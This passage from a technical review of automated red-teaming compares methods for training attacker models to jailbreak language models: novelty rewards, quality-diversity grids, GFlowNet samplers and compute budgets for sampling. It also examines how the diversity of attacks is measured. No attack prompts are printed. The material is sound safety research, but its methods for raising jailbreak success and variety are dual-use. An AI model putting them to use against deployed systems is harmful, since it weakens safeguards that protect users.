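However, the jailbreak attackers mostly failed to meet their goals. Success in this part of the table means that the moderation score exceeded 0.5. Judged by each goal's own questions, the attacker with goals and examples succeeded 15% of the time, the two with a difference term 3%, and the curiosity-driven one 1%. The averaging probably contributed, because an attack that triggers the moderation score but misses the goal still receives half of R_success. This allows the kind of neglect that multiplying the other terms was meant to prevent.

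Some of the variety also comes from outside, through the examples, as it did for Padmakumar and colleagues. When Beutel and colleagues tested the parts separately on jailbreaks, in single runs, similarity to the example increased variety much more than the goal's question did.

### The price of rewarding difference

A novelty reward changes during training. Under Hong's reward, an attack that gets a high reward at first gets a lower one later because it has become part of the history. The attacker's input doesn't include that history, so the attacker has to learn through weight updates that a formerly good attack no longer gets a high reward. In Beutel's design, the input includes the earlier attempts, so the attacker can learn a stable rule of writing something unlike them.

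The changing reward also affects what the search produces. Zhao and colleagues found that toxicity and λ rose and fell in waves, with λ slightly behind. They argue that the waves are useful because each one pushes the attacker out of a familiar area, and because the search is meant to produce a collection of attacks rather than a trained attacker. Hong and colleagues likewise evaluate all the prompts written during training. Beutel and colleagues instead test the finished attacker on new goals, so their success rates aren't comparable with those of the other two papers.

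Novelty rewards are also sensitive to their settings. In Zhao's experiments, raising the weight of toxicity in Hong's reward from 0.3 to 0.4 increased success from 44% to 69%, and switching to nearest neighbours with the weight still at 0.4 lowered it to 48%. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may need tuning for each model or task. The constraint removes some of this tuning, since success stays close to the chosen τ.

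Even with fixed settings, results can vary widely between runs. The curiosity-driven attacker in Beutel's jailbreak experiment averaged a 69% success rate over three runs, plus or minus 42 points. A spread that wide means one run did far worse than the other two, for example 21% against about 93% for each of the others. This version compared each attack with only the last ten batches, so Hong's original might vary less. But Beutel and colleagues also report that their own method varies greatly between runs and is sensitive to how they shaped the reward.

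Finally, nonsense can score as novel. Beutel's attackers made their attacks count as more different by adding arbitrary text, which is why the reward includes a length term. Against Dolly, Hong's attacker sometimes wrote unfinished sentences, which Dolly continued instead of treating as instructions. In Zhao's experiments with Hong's reward, several of the printed successes join words with hyphens into compounds that nobody uses. These compounds presumably score well on word novelty because they overlap with very little in the history. All of Hong's trained attackers easily passed the gibberish check, with an average gibberish probability of about 10% or less. But the check only measures whether a prompt looks like language, so a grammatical request that makes no sense can pass.

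## How can a search cover many kinds of attack at once?

Two other approaches aim for variety without adding a novelty reward. Quality-diversity search divides attacks into predefined kinds and looks for the best attack of each kind. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) is a model trained to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, so it produces a good attack almost as often as a slightly better one.

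### A separate contest for each kind

The standard quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015. It keeps a grid with one solution, here an attack, in each cell. Suppose the grid has two risk categories and two attack styles. Each number is a judge's score for the harmfulness of the model's answer to that cell's current attack.

| | Role play | Hypothetical |
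|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hate speech | 0.4 | 0.3 |

One pass then goes as follows:

1. The search picks a stored attack at random, say the role-play attack on fraud.
2. It picks another cell to aim for, say hypothetical requests for hate speech. A language model rewrites the attack to fit, changing first the subject and then the style.
3. The target model answers the new attack, and the judge scores the answer 0.5.
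4. Because 0.5 beats the 0.3 of that cell's holder, the new attack takes the cell. The original attack stays in its own cell.

Suppose a search finds a hypothetical request for hate speech that scores 0.5, and its best attack so far scores 0.8. A search that kept only its best attack would discard the new one. If the search instead keeps a grid of attacks, sorted by style and type of harm, it compares the new attack only with other hypothetical requests for hate speech.

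*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to attacks on language models. Its grid had ten risk categories and ten styles, and Llama 2 70B was used both to rewrite attacks and to judge the results. The search aimed more often at cells with weak attacks. The judge compared the target model's answer to the new attack with its answer to the attack already in the cell, and chose the more unsafe one. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparing answers to scoring them one at a time because language models' judgments match people's more often in comparisons. A score also has a maximum, and no new attack can beat one that has already reached it.

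After 2,000 passes, about 92% of the 100 stored attacks worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the best attack found for each cell, so they aren't comparable with the success rate of all the attacks an attacker model writes. They also count any answer that GPT-4 judged unsafe as a success. Getting one particular harmful answer was much harder. When Samvelyan and colleagues aimed 1,000 attacks at 100 specific harmful behaviours and allowed four answers to each attack, 8 attacks worked according to one classifier and 66 according to another.

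Borrowing attacks from other cells seems to help. The search did worse both when it wrote every attack from scratch and when it altered attacks only within their own cells. An attack on one subject can evidently be a starting point for an attack on another.

But borrowing can also bring back mode collapse, because the categories overlap and small variations of one strong attack can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discarded new attacks worded too much like the ones they came from, which removed about 24% of them. Without this filter, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

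### Training attackers to fill the grid

Rainbow Teaming prompts existing language models without training them and assumes that each rewritten attack belongs in its intended cell. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train the attackers and check which cell each attack belongs in. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells.

They train four attacker models based on GPT-2, each responsible for some of the styles. At each step, an attacker receives the name and description of a risk category c and a style s, and writes an attack x. Its reward is the average, over the target model's answers y, of

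P(c | x, y) × P(s | x) × P(unsafe | x, y).

The judge Llama Guard 3 supplies the first and third factors, and a general-purpose language model supplies the second. Because the factors are multiplied, a harmful answer scores low if the attack has the wrong style or produces the wrong kind of harm. Every 400 steps, the method reassigns the styles, giving each attacker in turn the unassigned style that it writes most often. A separate store for each cell keeps common kinds of attack from crowding out rare ones in the training data.

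The table shows coverage, which is the share of cells that contain an attack, and the QD-score, which is the sum of the harm scores over all cells (at most 154).

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Success-only training | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
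| Fine-tuning with named cells | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

A cell counts as filled even if its attack draws a harmless answer, so 98% coverage doesn't mean that 98% of the kinds of attack work. Dividing each score by the number of filled cells gives an average of 0.69 for Wang's method and 0.70 for the GFlowNet on Llama 3.1. The averages are 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma 2, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen2.5. So the improvement comes mostly from filling more cells, not from stronger attacks in each one.

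The fourth row suggests that much of the coverage comes from imitating labelled examples. These attackers had only imitated example attacks labelled with their cells, with no reinforcement learning, and they covered at least as many cells as the GFlowNet. Padmakumar's attackers likewise got much of their variety from instructions that named a tactic. The number of specialists seems to matter less for coverage. On Gemma 2, coverage stayed at 96–98%, while the score was 91.3 with two attackers, 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight.

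Two features of the comparison favour Wang's method. Rainbow Teaming started from the raw example attacks, whereas the trained attackers started from a set that another attack method had already improved. The judges used for the training reward also computed the final scores, so Wang's attackers trained on nearly the same quantity that the table reports. Wang and colleagues checked part of this second problem by having a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles. The scores of Wang's attackers fell to 96.2, 91.9 and 117.4, still well above the GFlowNet's 71.7, 73.7 and 91.8. The check kept Llama Guard's harm scores, so it can't reveal errors in them.

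### A grid reports only what it names

People choose the grid's axes, and their choice limits which results the search can record. Wang's list of attack styles includes direct requests, which Rainbow Teaming's list lacked. A Rainbow Teaming grid therefore had no cell to record that a target model answers a harmful question asked outright.

The search may still find an attack of an unlisted kind by accident, but the style judge must label it with whichever of the 11 names seems closest. If the attack loses to that cell's holder, the search discards it. If it wins, the grid shows it under the listed name, and an evaluator would have to read the attack to notice anything new. Full coverage therefore means only that the search has an attack for every kind on the list.

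A longer list helps, but each new axis multiplies the number of cells to search. A third axis with ten values would turn Wang and colleagues' 154 cells into 1,540. They describe their categories as one practical choice among several and leave the effect of other choices to future work.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet needs no list of kinds. If R(x) is the reward for attack x, which must not be negative, the attacker should write x with probability

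p(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z = Σ R(x) over all possible attacks.

For the same three attacks, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, maximising expected reward puts all the probability on the first. Under the GFlowNet condition, Z is the sum of the rewards, 2.8, and the attacks get probabilities of 36%, 32% and 32%.

A real attacker chooses among far more than three texts, most of them useless. Suppose there are also a million prompts with a reward of 0.001 each. Z rises to 1,002.8, and the three good attacks together make up only 0.28% of what the attacker writes. The usual remedy is to raise the reward to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, the attacker almost never writes the useless prompts, and all three good attacks keep a sizeable share. With β = 0.01, it almost never writes the two attacks with a reward of 0.9 either, so it collapses onto a single attack again, as it did with a weak drift penalty.

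The condition has a close relation to reinforcement learning. Take log R(x) as the reward and add the entropy of the attacker's output. The quantity to maximise is then

Σ p(x) log R(x) − Σ p(x) log p(x) = log Z − KL(p ‖ R/Z).

Log Z doesn't depend on the attacker, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals R/Z. So maximising reward plus entropy gives exactly the GFlowNet condition, provided the reward is log R and the entropy has a weight of 1.

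This equivalence is direct for text, because a sequence of tokens can be written in only one order. But a molecule can be assembled from its parts in several orders, and the simple version then favours molecules that can be built in more ways. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) shows that adjusting the rewards extends the equivalence to such cases.

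For attacks on language models, then, a GFlowNet is not a wholly different objective from an entropy bonus. Its practical difference lies more in the training. The common method, trajectory balance, minimises

loss(x) = [log Z + log p(x) − log R(x)]².

GFlowNet training lowers an attack's probability when it is too high for the attack's reward and raises it when it is too low. The loss can be computed on any attack text, including one stored hundreds of steps earlier, so a GFlowNet can replay rare successful attacks. An attacker trained only on its current samples can lose such an attack before generating it again.

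### When almost nothing works

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, tested this on models that are now old. They used the reward

R(x) = exp(average log toxicity / β) × u(x)^(1/γ),

where u(x) is the probability of the attack under the attacker model before training, and β and γ set the weights of the two factors. With γ = 1, the result has the same form as the penalised optimum of ordinary reinforcement learning.

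The attacks were varied and successful against GPT-2 and Dolly, which had little or no safety training. Against safety-trained models, the success rate dropped sharply, to 11.6% on Gemma 2B. Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward had become too sparse. If the target refuses almost every prompt, the toxicity factor gives the attacker little to learn from, and the reward for ordinary-sounding text can outweigh the reward from the few attacks that work.

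Toxicity and likelihood are hard to balance even among successful attacks. Lee and colleagues give three examples whose toxicity factors are almost equal, with logarithms between −0.06 and −0.01. The logarithms of their likelihood factors are −83, −88 and −26. By these numbers, the third attack is more than 10²⁴ times as likely as either of the others, though it is also the shortest, and longer texts nearly always have lower probabilities.

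To fix this, they add a second stage of training. They collect the attacks written during the first stage and keep those above fixed thresholds for toxicity and likelihood. They then fine-tune the untrained attacker to imitate the kept attacks, weighting them all equally. The attack success rate on Gemma 2B rose from 11.6% to 85.2%. With Llama 2 7B as the target, the second stage took two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first.

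The retrained attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward. The thresholds turn a graded reward into a yes/no one, which removes the large differences in reward between attacks that all work. Retraining also made the results much less sensitive to β, whereas with the first stage alone, changing β greatly reduced either success or variety.

However, the second stage can only spread the attacker's output across attacks like those the first stage found. On Llama 2 7B, the GFlowNet stage collected 9,021 usable attacks, and the retrained attacker succeeded 62.7% of the time. When Lee and colleagues used Hong's novelty reward in the first stage instead, they collected no usable attacks, so the second stage had no examples to imitate.

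### Removing the unknown total

Z is a sum over every possible attack, far too many to list, so trajectory balance learns an estimate of it. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the instability in GFlowNet training to this estimate. If it is too high, every attack in a batch looks too likely and training lowers all their probabilities, while an estimate that is too low raises them. These effects cancel on average for attacks the model has just written, though not exactly in a small batch. For stored attacks, they may not cancel even on average.

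Their contrastive loss compares two attacks:

loss(x₁, x₂) = [log p(x₁)/p(x₂) − log R(x₁)/R(x₂)]².

Z drops out because it is the same for both attacks. In the three-attack example, the loss for the first two attacks is zero when the first is 1.11 times as likely as the second, whatever the value of Z. Removing Z does not change which distribution minimizes the loss. Let f(x) = log p(x) − log R(x). The loss is the squared difference between f(x₁) and f(x₂), so it is zero for all pairs only if f is constant. Probabilities sum to 1, so the constant must be −log Z, which is the original GFlowNet condition.

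Two further changes deal with errors in the reward. The same attack can get different scores on different tries, so training skips pairs whose rewards are too close to tell apart. With a threshold of 0.5 in log reward, it skips any pair whose rewards differ by less than a factor of about 1.65. It would skip all three pairs in the example, and could rank those attacks only through comparisons with much weaker or stronger ones. Kwon and colleagues prove that skipping pairs doesn't change the optimum as long as a chain of the remaining comparisons connects all attacks.

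The other change is a fluency rule. The judge gives some gibberish a harm score of 0.2–0.3, and there is far more gibberish than language, so gibberish can dominate the search just as the million useless prompts did above. Without any protection against gibberish, the search found no working attacks with either the old loss or the new one. Kwon and colleagues set the reward to zero, or nearly so, if a prompt's seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average under a reference model. Unlike Lee's likelihood factor, this rule doesn't favour short or commonplace prompts among those that pass.

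The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the attacker and its instruction-tuned version as the target. Each method produced 1,024 attacks. The last column counts groups of successful attacks with similar meanings.

| Method | Success rate | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Success-only training (PPO) | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with Hong's curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet with learned Z | 93.8% | 18 |
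| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Stable-GFlowNet found more than seven times as many unique attacks as the ordinary GFlowNet at about the same success rate. The baseline comparisons have limitations. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that Kwon and colleagues did not retrain for this target, and nearly all its successes were unique, so more attempts might have found many more unique attacks. Rainbow Teaming's success rate is doubtful because another table in the paper lists only 38 successes among its 1,024 attacks (3.7%). The GFlowNet baseline appears to be the first stage of Lee's method without the retraining that made it work on safety-trained models.

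The target model was also small. Kwon and colleagues' method still found the largest number of unique attacks on models that the attackers had not trained against, including 35 on Gemma 3 4B and 52 on Llama 3.2 3B. However, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on each.

Their ablations make it possible to see which change did most.

| Loss | Protection against gibberish | Unique attacks | Success rate |
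|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Z | Likelihood factor | 14 | not given |
| Learned Z | Fluency rule | 67 | 85.8% |
| Batch average in place of Z | Fluency rule | 106 | 91.4% |
| Contrastive | Fluency rule | 108 | 82.9% |
| Contrastive, ignoring close pairs | Fluency rule | 121 | 92.2% |

The fluency rule alone raised the count from 14 to 67, the largest single step. Removing the learned Z added about 40 more, but the simpler method of subtracting the batch's average f from each attack's f and minimising the squares did this equally well. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that this method matches the contrastive loss, but argue that pairs are still useful because training can skip the close pairs.

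The two losses are equivalent, because the average squared difference over all pairs in a batch is twice the variance, which the simpler method minimises. The 8.5-point gap between success rates of 91.4% and 82.9% must therefore come from chance or an implementation detail. Ignoring close pairs raised success by 9.3 points, hardly more than that gap, so its benefit is much less certain than that of removing Z.

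### Named categories or a reliable reward

A grid needs a list of categories and a way to steer attacks into them. Rainbow Teaming used handwritten examples for each style, and Wang's method needs a judge that can recognise the styles. With these, the search tries attacks in every cell, including those where they rarely work.

A GFlowNet needs no categories, but its reward has to be reliable on anything the attacker might write. In a grid, a prompt that the judge scores too highly takes one cell, although rewriting it may spread the error to others. In a GFlowNet, an attack's share of the samples depends on the total reward of all other texts, so even a small error can dominate the output if it affects enough texts. Kwon and colleagues knew of one such error, which the fluency rule guards against, and they note that the judge's other biases remain.

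Sampling in proportion to reward doesn't guarantee broad coverage either. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks fell into seven of Llama Guard's 14 risk categories, most often violent crime. That was more than the ordinary GFlowNet's four or Rainbow Teaming's five, but a developer who needs evidence on all 14 would have to search for the other seven separately.

Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches by training their specialists with a GFlowNet loss. They use the grid to decide which kind of attack to practise and the GFlowNet to vary the attacks within each kind. The combination needs both a list of categories and a trustworthy judge. It could find several unfamiliar tactics within one cell, but someone would still have to read the attacks to recognise those tactics.

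## How is the diversity of attacks measured, and when does the measure mislead?

Stable-GFlowNet found more unique attacks than the other methods Kwon and colleagues tested, but it ranked fourth out of five on two other measures in the same paper.

| Method | Unique attacks | Average embedding distance | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 21 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
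| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Both rankings can be right, because the first column depends on how many different attacks a method found, while the other two depend on how different two typical attacks are. Jailbreak-R1 found about 75 working attacks in 1,024 tries, nearly all different. Stable-GFlowNet found about 950, or seven for every unique one, so two of its attacks picked at random are more likely to be alike than two of Jailbreak-R1's.

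### What each measure ignores

Self-BLEU measures how much wording the attacks in a set share. It scores each attack against the others using BLEU, a machine translation metric based on how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts, and averages the results. It doesn't account for meaning, so a reworded attack counts as a new one. It also depends on the size of the set, because an attack is more likely to match something among 900 others than among 20. Hong and colleagues avoid this by averaging over 100 random subsets of 100 attacks each. If Kwon and colleagues scored only working attacks, as the small vocabularies they report suggest, part of the gap between 0.07 and 0.64 may arise because one set had 75 attacks and the other had 950.

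Casper and colleagues rewarded average embedding distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of attacks. It reflects differences in meaning but levels off at about ten kinds of attack, so it is a poor guide to how many kinds there are.

The number of unique attacks depends on the similarity cutoff and the clustering method. Greedy clustering goes through the working attacks one by one and starts a new group whenever an attack's similarity to every existing group is below the cutoff, which Kwon and colleagues set at 0.7. In one comparison, Jailbreak-R1's 79 working attacks formed 78 groups under greedy clustering but only 8 under HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters, so one-off attacks add little to the count. The same switch raised the ordinary GFlowNet's count from 15 to 18, putting it ahead of Jailbreak-R1. Stable-GFlowNet came first under all three methods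 tested, with between 81 and 107 groups.

Category coverage is the share of named categories or grid cells that contain at least one attack, so it doesn't reflect how evenly the attacks are spread. An attacker that writes 990 role-play attacks and one attack in each of ten other styles covers all eleven styles.

Entropy over strategy labels takes the proportions into account. Suppose an attacker uses four strategies with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

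H = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94 nats.

The effective number of strategies is e^H, because k equally common strategies have an entropy of ln k. The four strategies here have an effective number of about 2.6. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies this measure to attacks that GPT-4o labeled by dominant strategy, using a list of 35. The effective number was 4.6 for an attacker trained against a target model that was also learning, and 1.9 for an attacker trained alone. Even the more varied attacker therefore concentrated on a small part of the list.

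Entropy gives a fair amount of weight to rare strategies. If one strategy makes up 90% of attacks and a second makes up the rest, the entropy is 0.33 nats. Dividing the last 10% evenly among ten strategies raises it to 0.56, even though the attacker relies on its favourite as much as before. *ASPIRE* (2026), an automated search for prompt injections against AI agents, therefore also reports the Gini–Simpson index, which is the chance that two randomly drawn vulnerabilities belong to different categories:

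1 − Σ p².

In the same example, this index rises only from 0.18 to 0.19. Its weakness is that five equally common categories score 0.8 whether the full list has five categories or fifty. Entropy divided by its maximum for the full list falls from 1 to 0.41 when the list grows from five to fifty, so there is good reason to report both measures.

### Four test cases

Four imaginary sets of attacks help to separate the measures.

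| Set of attacks | Self-BLEU | Embedding distance | Unique attacks | Strategy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tactic on ten topics | Fooled if the wording changes | Fooled: too high | Fooled: about ten | Correct: one strategy |
| Ten tactics on one topic | Mostly correct | Fooled: too low | May merge some | Correct: ten strategies |
| Ten paraphrases of one attack | Fooled: too varied | Correct: low | Correct if the cutoff is low enough | Correct: one strategy |
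| Ten random strings | Fooled: highly varied | Probably fooled | Correct if only working attacks count | Fooled if every text must get a label |

The first two rows matter most in practice. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two embedding models and two lists of strategies to measure the distances between attack prompts for 50 harmful requests. Prompts with the same strategy but different requests were 0.60–0.65 apart on average, compared with 0.35–0.45 for prompts with the same request but different strategies. By this measure, one strategy applied to ten requests looks 1.4 to 1.9 times as diverse as ten strategies applied to one request.

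The count of unique attacks has the same bias because it uses the same kind of similarity. In Song's figures, two uses of one tactic on different topics have a similarity of about 0.4, far below a cutoff of 0.7, so they count as separate attacks. Different tactics on one topic average 0.55–0.65, close enough to the cutoff that some pairs would count as one. Coverage depends on the axis measured, since one template could fill every risk category while covering a single style.

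Random strings share no wording and draw no harmful answers, so dropping failed attacks removes all of them except those the judge wrongly marks as successes. Strategy labels need an "other" option for such strings. Without one, the labelling model has to assign each string a strategy, and if it picks different ones, nonsense looks like a wide range of tactics.

### Spread within each request

Tava's retention ratio, from *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, is the measure behind the finding that three attackers kept only 61–63% of their original spread. Let d_b be the average embedding distance between all pairs of valid attacks on request b. The ratio is

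retention = Σ d_b(trained attacker) / Σ d_b(untrained attacker),

where both sums run over the same 25 requests. A value of 1 means that the trained attacker's attacks on each request are, on the whole, as spread out as the untrained attacker's.

Comparing only attacks on the same request removes the influence of topic. The experimenter chooses the requests, so their variety is not evidence of the attacker's diversity, yet an average over all pairs would mostly reflect it. With eight attacks on each of 26 requests, only about 3% of all possible pairs share a request, so that average would barely change if the attacks on each request became more alike.

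However, a ratio computed within requests doesn't show whether an attacker reuses the same eight templates on every request, since the eight attacks on any one request still differ. Song and colleagues deal with this much as Beutel and colleagues did, by removing whatever identifies the request from each embedding. What remains reflects the persona, framing and output format, so the researchers can compare attacks on different requests.

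Song's figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much the ratio should fall when an attacker stops varying its strategy. Within a request, the average distance is 0.35–0.45 between prompts with different strategies and 0.28–0.32 between prompts with the same strategy. An attacker that went from never repeating a strategy to always using the same one would therefore have a ratio of about 0.71–0.81. Tava's criterion for reduced diversity was a ratio below 0.75, which could miss even a complete loss of variety in strategy. The measured ratio of 0.61–0.63 is below the whole estimated range, which suggests that attacks using the same strategy also became more alike. The comparison is only approximate because Tava used a different embedding model.

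### The effect of attack length

Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, so an attacker that only became wordier would seem to produce less diverse attacks. Before training, the average embedding distance was 0.24–0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20–0.21 for the longest third. By the end of training, the three attackers' attacks were 1.89, 1.16 and 2.07 times as long as at the start.

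Tava checked this by sorting pairs into three bands by average length (under 184 characters, 184 to 244, and over 244) and comparing trained with untrained attackers within each band. It weighted each band by its share of the untrained attacker's pairs and counted only bands in which both attackers had at least 15 pairs.

| Run | Retention | Length-matched retention | 95% interval, length-matched |
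|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.61–0.84 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.54–0.751 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.80 |

Greater length accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the apparent decline in diversity. All three intervals stay below 1, so the attacks did become less diverse, but none lies wholly below 0.75, and no run would have met Tava's criterion by the length-matched measure. The correction matters more earlier in training. After 16 updates, length matching raised the third run's ratio from 0.79 to 0.99, so greater length could explain nearly all of the apparent loss at that point.

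The matching on length is also incomplete. The top band has no upper limit, so attacks averaging over 400 characters were grouped with much shorter ones. In the first and third runs, that band held at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs from the eleventh update onwards. The second run is better evidence that length isn't the main cause of the fall in spread, because its spread fell just as far while its attacks grew by only 16%.

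### Measuring goals and tactics instead of text

Wang and colleagues argue that text distance is the wrong thing to measure. Someone defending a model wants to know what harm an attack produces and how it gets past the model's refusals. Two prompts can differ in nearly every word and still be the same attack. A filter on text distance also needs a cutoff, and they say that setting it too high reduces quality and setting it too low reduces diversity. They therefore define diversity by the two axes of their grid, risk category and attack style.

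Their results are weak evidence for this argument. Their attackers filled more of the grid than a GFlowNet did, but they were trained to fill it, so we would expect this whichever definition was better. Song's distances support the argument more directly, because they show how little an embedding changes when only the tactic changes.

Family labels lose information too. By the end of training, the entropy over families of tactics corresponded to about two effective families in Tava's first run and about four in the third. Both runs had a retention ratio of 0.63, so embedding spread did not show this clear difference in tactics. But family labels alone would not have revealed most of the narrowing in the third run, because its family entropy stayed within a fairly narrow range throughout training.

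These labels aren't an independent check on the spread, because each attack got the family whose short description was closest to it in the same embedding space. Nobody compared the labels with human judgements. An attack that combines several techniques gets only one label. Song and colleagues instead have a judge list every strategy in each turn of a conversation, which handles combinations but still depends on the judge and the list.

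### When the measure is also the reward

Evaluators use a diversity measure as a proxy for the number of different weaknesses found. A higher score probably means more variety when the attacks weren't optimised for the measure. But training an attacker on the score favours any text that raises it, including odd compound words that share no wording with earlier attacks. The score then reflects how well the attacker learned its reward, and it would rise whether or not the attacker found more weaknesses.

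A fair comparison should therefore use a measure that none of the attackers trained on. It should also count only successful attacks and include their number. Hong and colleagues found that an attacker trained only for success had high embedding diversity against GPT2-alpaca, although few of its attacks drew highly toxic answers. *PLAGUE* (2025), which tests multi-turn attacks, averages embedding distance over successful attacks on the same harmful target and leaves out targets with fewer than two successes, so two methods' averages may cover different targets.

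"Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models" measured diversity only among attacks above a toxicity threshold, in subsets of equal size. But its two measures, Self-BLEU and embedding distance, were also the curiosity-driven attacker's two novelty rewards. The baselines were trained on neither, so the comparison favored the curiosity-driven attacker. The most useful evidence comes from a version rewarded only for low word overlap, because its attacks also became more varied in meaning, which it was not rewarded for.

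Wang and colleagues score their attackers on the same grid they used to compute the reward, and when they checked the results with a different model, they replaced only the style labels. Their coverage measure also counts failed attacks, so the comparison only partly meets the standard.

Song and colleagues come closer with their count of strategies. They trained with one list of strategies and counted distinct successful strategies with another, finding 1.6 to 2.0 times as many as the strongest baseline on three frontier models. But the count rises with the number of successes, and their attacker also succeeded more often. Against Claude Opus 4.6, its single-try success rate on one benchmark was about four times that of the next-best method. Comparing equal numbers of successful attacks would show how much of the advantage is variety. Their other main result is a diversity score 2.1 times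 that of a similarly successful baseline. This score uses embeddings with the request removed, and part of the reward is calculated in much the same way.

The unique-attack comparison by Kwon and colleagues meets both conditions. Their reward contains no diversity term, and they count only working attacks. Their training stores only attacks that differ enough from one another, but the ordinary GFlowNet uses a similar filter. They also repeated the count with a harm classifier that the attackers hadn't trained on, and Stable-GFlowNet still had 107 unique attacks, compared with 23 for Jailbreak-R1, 20 for Rainbow Teaming and 15 for the ordinary GFlowNet. The measure is still biased towards topics, so some of the 107 may be one tactic applied to several subjects.

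Kwon and colleagues also ran a test that needs neither text distances nor categories. They trained the target model to refuse one method's attacks and then attacked it with another's. When they trained it on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded. When they trained it on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's succeeded. This suggests that Stable-GFlowNet's attacks cover most of the ordinary GFlowNet's. However, a model that had learned to refuse almost everything would produce the same low figure. The researchers found that the model's score on a general knowledge test had barely changed, but such a test doesn't measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks.

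## What do these searches show that a single success rate hides?

In tests by Kwon and colleagues, success-only training and Stable-GFlowNet both succeeded on about 92% of tries, but success-only training found 3 unique attacks and Stable-GFlowNet found 134. A single success rate hides this difference, and it can also hide harmful answers that a model gives too rarely to appear in one sample. Searches that optimize for entropy or diversity are meant to reveal both, but some of their reported gains come from simpler changes, such as drawing more samples.

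### Spending compute on samples

Beyer and colleagues describe an attack by the number of steps T in which it improves the prompt and the number of answers nₜ that it samples at each step t. The result is the most harmful answer found at any step. GCG has n = (0, …, 0, 1), because it optimises for hundreds of steps and then reads one answer. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which alters the request at random and never optimises, has n = (1, …, 1). An attacker with a compute budget B chooses T and the nₜ subject to

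Σ (cost of step t + nₜ × cost of one answer) ≤ B.

An optimisation step uses far more compute than generating an answer. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a GCG step uses as much compute as 92 answers. The figure is 322 for AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts, and 35 for PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt. A GCG attack of 250 steps therefore uses as much compute as 23,000 answers, and running two fewer steps would free enough compute for 184 more answers.

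To find the best split between optimisation steps and samples, Beyer and colleagues ran five existing attacks on four open models, saved the prompt from every step, and sampled many answers to each prompt. This let them calculate how well different combinations would have done. Drawing 100–200 samples and optimising for far fewer steps matched the standard attacks with the least compute, cutting it by a factor of up to 100. With compute held equal, sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. When they varied both quantities for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of samples was at or near 500, the most they tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

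Drawing all the samples from the final prompt worked about as well as spreading them over the last few steps or the whole run. Different prompts from one run therefore seem to add little to repeated sampling from a single prompt. But this is a weak test of prompt variety, because GCG changes only one token per step.

None of these gains came from an entropy objective, because the five attacks kept their usual objectives and only the number of steps and samples changed. Only the separate comparison at equal sample counts tests whether an entropy objective helps, and its advantage there was small or absent by the end of the search.

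### How sampling changes the comparison between models

The next table compares two of the models. Beyer and colleagues matched compute relative to model size here, so the GCG figures differ from the earlier ones for 250 steps. REINFORCE-GCG is the version of GCG that optimises a judge's score, and BEAST builds a suffix from tokens sampled from the model.

| Attack | Gemma 3 1B, ASR@1 | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1 | Gemma 3 1B, ASR@50 | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@50 |
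|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| AutoDAN | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BEAST | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| PAIR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

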